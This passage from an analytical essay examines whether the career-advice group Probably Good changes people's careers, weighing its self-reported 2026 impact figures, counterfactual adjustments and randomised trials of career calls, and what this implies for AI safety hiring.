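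*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* applies the argument to individuals and recommends that they hedge across worldviews, especially early in their careers. Hedging is hard with only one career, so the paper suggests donating from a well-paid job or working on projects that support several causes.

The gap between the two kinds of advice may also be narrowing. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the EA movement, proposed that the movement take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. He included neglected subjects such as the welfare of AI systems and their power to persuade people. Probably Good's May 2026 article on AI covers some of the same subjects.

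The last premise, that broad advice eventually brings people to AI, goes back to the founders. Sella Nevo argued in 2020 that people who get answers to the questions they already care about will also come across considerations they had not thought of.

Romain Barbe wrote in the comments on the 80,000 Hours announcement that he had discovered EA while looking for ways to do good with his career, and was "quite sure" he would have skipped a website specifically about AI or existential risk. He gradually came to see existential risk as a top priority. By 2025 he had managed the French translation of the 80,000 Hours career guide, given the largest share of his previous year's donations to AI, and co-founded a French fundraising group that expected to raise money for several AI jobs.

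Barbe's story shows that the route exists, but not how many people take it. It is also imperfect evidence for Probably Good, because the website he found was 80,000 Hours, which covered many causes but openly put AI first. Probably Good pushes its readers toward AI less strongly. And if AGI is a few years away, a route that takes several years loses much of its value for AI safety, so people who accept the second premise of the AI-focused case have reason to give the route less weight.

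A reader of the 2020 launch post suggested a trial in which Probably Good and 80,000 Hours would randomly assign applicants who suited both services to one or the other, then see who entered the priority paths. Another reader thought the trial would need a very large sample and pointed out that many people would use both services anyway.

### Should an adviser state a firm view?

Nick Laing, who criticised the 2025 change, said it had made sense to refer people to 80,000 Hours as long as it at least gave an impression of openness. If all its advice now led to AI, he felt that sending an undecided student there was "a bit of a bait and switch". Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the change was an improvement because, if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice led, it was far better to say so and let people make informed decisions.

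Jason thought advisers first had to decide how far to follow a client's wishes and how far to influence them. Most therapists are supposed to keep their own views in the background, and this does not make them dishonest. A recruiter, by contrast, tries to influence people's choices. In Jason's view, 80,000 Hours had been more like a doctor who makes decisions jointly with a patient, and never close to a therapist, but it was now moving towards recruitment.

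Jason's argument applies to an adviser who intends to follow the client's lead, but not to one who hides an intention to steer people, which is what worried Nanda. Probably Good has to be careful because its founders hoped from the start that broad advice would bring more people to the top priority paths. Someone who came for help with a climate career and learned of this hope later might feel as Laing did. However, the founders stated it publicly and promised to point out the assumptions behind each recommendation. If an adviser there privately thinks AI matters most, she need not open every call by saying so, but if a client asks, she should tell them and explain which assumptions lead her to that view.

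Career advice also needs to be honest about the job market. In February 2026, Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked how this message could be true when each new role seemed to attract hundreds of well-qualified applicants. Barnes replied that many applicants lack the particular skills and background knowledge that employers want, and that organisations with money can still struggle to manage more staff. He added that many useful jobs exist outside EA organisations. Laing was not satisfied and asked whether the field needed more jobs before it needed more people. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. He thought the restaurant should mention the limit in its advertising. Barnes's explanation is probably correct, but applicants need to hear it before they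 give up a job.

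## Evidence that Probably Good changes careers

Probably Good assessed its own impact and published the highlights in May 2026. They cover about a year and a half, starting around when it received its largest grant, in late 2024.

Career advisers count several kinds of outcome, which can be roughly ranked by importance. Clicks and subscribers rank lowest because they show only that a service has caught someone's attention. Next come small actions, such as going to an event or learning a skill, then changed career plans, and then career transitions, meaning moves into jobs that the adviser judges impactful. The good a person does in the job ranks highest. The higher-ranked outcomes are much harder to count.

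| Outcome | Probably Good's figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and subscribers | Over 150,000 clicks on roles a year and over 13,000 newsletter subscribers | Whether anyone applied for a job or read the newsletter |
| Small actions | Over 1,100 actions by more than 380 people | How much each action mattered |
| Changed plans | Over 190 people | Whether they followed the new plans |
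| Career transitions | Over 85 people | Whether they would have moved anyway |
| Good done in the job | No total | How much good the jobs do |

The ladder excludes the roughly 500 advising calls because they are work Probably Good did, not results of that work. The small actions include donating and volunteering, and average about three per person. Probably Good did not say whether the groups overlap. Someone who took a course, changed her plans and then found a job might be counted in all three, so the total number of people helped could be anywhere from about 380 to about 655.

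### Reading the figures

Probably Good reported 85 career transitions, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period, which implies that there were only about five before. The other reported multiples imply that it previously had about 450 newsletter subscribers and 4,000 clicks on jobs a year. These multiples are large mainly because the starting numbers were small. The rise in transitions is still a big improvement, though some of it could come from better follow-up, since an organisation with more advisers hears about more job changes. The final count should be a little higher, because the period had a few months left.

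The share of calls that lead to a new job can't be calculated from the 85 transitions and 500 calls, because the job board, the guides and the newsletter also led to transitions, and the headhunting and the 18 workshops, which had more than 380 participants, may have too. Many people also had their calls too recently to have changed jobs yet.

The job board alone could account for a fair number of the moves. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that its own board received 961,519 clicks in 2024 and that 142 people found opportunities there that year, or about one known placement for every 6,800 clicks. At that rate, 150,000 clicks would produce about 22 placements a year. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times its count, which would raise the estimate to as many as 66. However, its count includes some volunteer projects and grants,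 and users of the two boards may differ in how often they apply and how often they succeed.

The most important gap for AI safety is that Probably Good did not report how many of the 85 people went into each cause. Several dozen could have gone into AI safety, or almost none.

Outsiders have publicly described only two cases, neither in AI safety. Coefficient Giving describes one of them, Miri Muntean, a consultant who found Probably Good's guide to nonprofit entrepreneurship in late 2021. She had assumed she would start something later, with more experience, and had more or less resigned herself to doing good through donations. She credits the guide with helping her decide to apply to a charity incubator. In 2024 she co-founded the Access to Medicines Initiative, which works to keep contraceptives in stock at public health facilities. It helped the Nigerian state of Katsina pass a policy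 to fund contraceptives, and its work there is projected to protect more than 60,000 couples and save over 100 lives in a year.

Muntean's case reaches the highest level of outcome, but Probably Good shares the credit with the incubator, her colleagues and the state government. She also took more than two years to get from the guide to the charity. If that is typical, some of the recent transitions may come from work Probably Good did before it grew, and much of its work since then may not yet show up in the count. Coefficient Giving, which funds Probably Good and chose the example, accepts that career advice grants can be harder to evaluate than most of its other grants.

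The other case comes from Aidan Alexander of FarmKind, which raises money for work on factory farming. In a comment on Probably Good's May post, he thanked Probably Good because FarmKind's first hire, whom he called "excellent", had heard of FarmKind through it. An employer has no obvious reason to exaggerate this, but he did not say who else had applied or whether the person might have found the job another way.

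### Who would have moved anyway?

A commenter, SiobhanBall, asked Probably Good how it separated the career changes it had caused from those that would have happened anyway, "particularly in a tough market". Probably Good replied that it asks people how likely they were to make the change without its services, and looks at which services they used and any notes they provide. It described this as "very much a work in progress" and did not say whether it had adjusted the figure of 85.

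Asking people whether Probably Good changed their careers is sensible, but their answers are hard to trust. Someone who has just had a free, friendly call may overstate its effect to be generous, and someone else may forget that an article gave her the idea three years ago. Even honest people have to guess what they would have done without Probably Good.

The adjustment can be large. In an earlier user survey by 80,000 Hours, about half of 2,138 respondents said the organisation had increased their impact, but only 266 thought there was more than a 30 per cent chance that it had caused them to take a new job or graduate course.

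Suppose four people who changed jobs say their chances of doing so without Probably Good were 90, 70, 50 and 10 per cent. Probably Good gets credit for 10, 30, 50 and 90 per cent of their moves, which adds up to 1.8 transitions. Dividing by four gives a counterfactual share of 45 per cent.

Multiplying the 85 transitions by the share that would not have happened without Probably Good, and by the share that were into AI safety, gives an estimate of how many extra people it has brought into the field. The table uses invented rates for both shares and assumes that Probably Good has not already adjusted its figure.

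| Counterfactual share | Extra transitions, all causes | If 10% are in AI safety | If 25% are in AI safety | If 50% are in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51 | 5.1 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| 30% | 25.5 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The answer ranges from less than one person to about 25. In a field of more than a thousand people, 25 would be a respectable contribution from an organisation that does not specialise in AI, while one would make little difference.

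The table may also overstate how many people Probably Good adds to AI safety, because it uses the same counterfactual share for every cause. People interested in AI safety can turn to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot or Successif, so they may need Probably Good less than people interested in global health do. If a quarter of the moves were into AI safety, and the counterfactual share were 15 per cent for those and 35 per cent for the rest, the average would still be 30 per cent, but the number of extra people in AI safety would fall from 6.4 to 3.2.

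The counterfactual share also affects the cost of each extra transition. If Probably Good spent three-quarters of its two-year, $2 million grant during this period and no other money, each transition cost about $17,600. At a counterfactual share of 30 per cent, each extra transition cost about $59,000. Probably Good's actual spending may have been quite different.

### How similar organisations check their results

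High Impact Professionals estimated that it supported more than 50 transitions in 2025, which is close to Probably Good's rate of about 57 a year (85 in a year and a half). High Impact Professionals did this with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff and many volunteers, although its participants already had the experience that employers want.

It also removed a few transitions from its earlier totals because they had never happened. Probably Good has not explained when it counts a transition. If it counts people when they accept an offer, it may need to make similar corrections.

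Employers can confirm whether someone took a job and, unlike job seekers, can compare that person with the runner-up, but they usually don't know what the person would have done otherwise. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of around 181 new placements. It also learned that weaker candidates were applying through the board in greater numbers than in 2024, which click counts would not have shown, though employers' median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10. Probably Good's board has grown very quickly and could easily have the same problem, so it would be worth surveying the employers that list jobs there.

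For headhunting, 80,000 Hours uses a stricter test, looking for cases where an employer hired someone who had not applied by another route and whom it was not otherwise considering. It found 15 such cases in roughly the first half of 2025. Probably Good could apply this test to the 11 roles it headhunted for, but its May summary gives the number of referrals without saying how many people got the jobs.

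Animal Advocacy Careers has tried to combine these questions in a single measure. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Advocacy Careers Program Achievements* (2022) describes a unit roughly equal to making a top candidate appear "out of nowhere" and take an average job at an effective animal charity. The unit accounts for the job's importance and what would have happened without the course. From 2022, Animal Advocacy Careers based its estimates on interviews with people who had taken its online course and then found a relevant job. It put the total from the known paid jobs at 5 units. This measure is more useful than a plain count of jobs, but it depends heavily on the interviewer's judgement.

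All of these organisations evaluated their own work. upReach, a British charity that gives career support to undergraduates from poorer backgrounds, was evaluated independently. NatCen's *Impact evaluation of the upReach programme* found that participants were more likely to get skilled jobs and full-time work, and that they earned more as graduates. Probably Good would be harder for an outsider to evaluate. Evaluators with different priorities can still agree on how much graduates earn, but one who thinks AI is the top priority could score the same 85 moves very differently from one who cares most about farmed animals.

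The EA Survey offers another outside check. In 2024, 34 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the biggest influences on their ability to have an impact, second only to personal connections. The written results discuss several smaller services, including a mentoring scheme, but not Probably Good. This is only weak evidence against Probably Good, because the survey reaches people already in EA, which many of its readers are not, and because most of its recent growth came after the survey.

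### Proposals for a better test

In the comments on Probably Good's 2020 launch post, the founders said they would at first track changes in people's values, beliefs and plans, then look at careers instead once people had had time to change jobs. They expected the early measures to be noisy and the samples small, so they planned to rely heavily on qualitative evidence.

They also suggested a test of whether broad advice leads people towards the careers 80,000 Hours recommends. It would compare the later careers of people who had discovered 80,000 Hours through Probably Good with those of people who had discovered it elsewhere. This would be cheap, but the two groups would probably differ from the start. If fewer of Probably Good's readers went into AI safety, that might only mean that fewer had been interested in it to begin with. Asking everyone about their interests at the outset would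 reduce this problem but not remove it.

A reader proposed a randomised trial with 80,000 Hours, which would address this problem much better. Every participant would be guaranteed a call, and the organisations would also check who stayed in the priority paths and was doing well there.

The commenter who doubted the trial cited the large sample, the overlap in users and the organisations' different aims. 80,000 Hours hoped a few people would enter its top paths, while Probably Good hoped many would make modest improvements. Another limit is that the trial would show which service worked better, but not whether either was better than no advice.

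### A trial of career calls

Animal Advocacy Careers compared advice with no advice in two randomised trials, which it reported in 2021. One tested a careers call of about an hour, similar in style to 80,000 Hours' calls. It invited 68 of the 134 applicants at random and turned down the other 66. Six months after people applied, it asked both groups about their attitudes, their plans, the steps they had taken and how much good they now expected to do.

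The people it had invited were about 10 percentage points more likely to report a new role that they thought would help them do more for animals, a difference of at most about seven people in a group of 68. They also rated their expected impact slightly higher. There was no clear effect on attitudes, and the difference in career plans was not statistically significant.

Many people never answered the later survey, and more of them were in the group that had been turned away. This could bias the result in either direction. The calls would look more effective than they were if applicants who found good jobs by themselves did not reply, and less effective if those who gave up on animal work did not reply. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data by other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

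Animal Advocacy Careers also checked applicants' jobs on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied, and thought the results were promising. This check does not depend on survey responses, and it leaves less room for people to flatter the adviser. A commenter who had helped with the research wanted someone to rate the jobs without knowing which applicants had received a call. He still thought Animal Advocacy Careers should have been more tentative about its results.

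The second trial tested a nine-week online course with 321 applicants. Only 42 of the 161 people invited finished it. Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that the calls helped each person slightly more but that the course was better value, because an extra student cost almost nothing while an extra call took about two hours of staff time. This comparison is weak because the two services attracted different sorts of people.

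These trials are probably the most relevant evidence on whether Probably Good's calls work, and they modestly support the idea that a single conversation can help. They provide little evidence about AI safety, since every applicant was interested in animals.

Turning people away at random also has a drawback. Animal Advocacy Careers said in its review of 2020 that it would not do this again. More recently, it reported a simple total of 105 roles filled in five years.

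Probably Good could avoid some of that cost if it has more suitable applicants than it can advise. It would have to turn some of them down anyway, and could choose among equally promising ones by lottery, as a commenter suggested in 2020. If 10 per cent of people would change jobs without a call and 20 per cent would with one, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At 40 calls a month, Probably Good could advise 200 people in five months and check LinkedIn for job changes a year or two later.

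Finding an effect on AI safety careers alone would be much harder. If a call raised the share of people entering the field from 2 to 4 per cent, the trial would need more than 1,100 people in each group to detect the increase, and the calls would take over two years.
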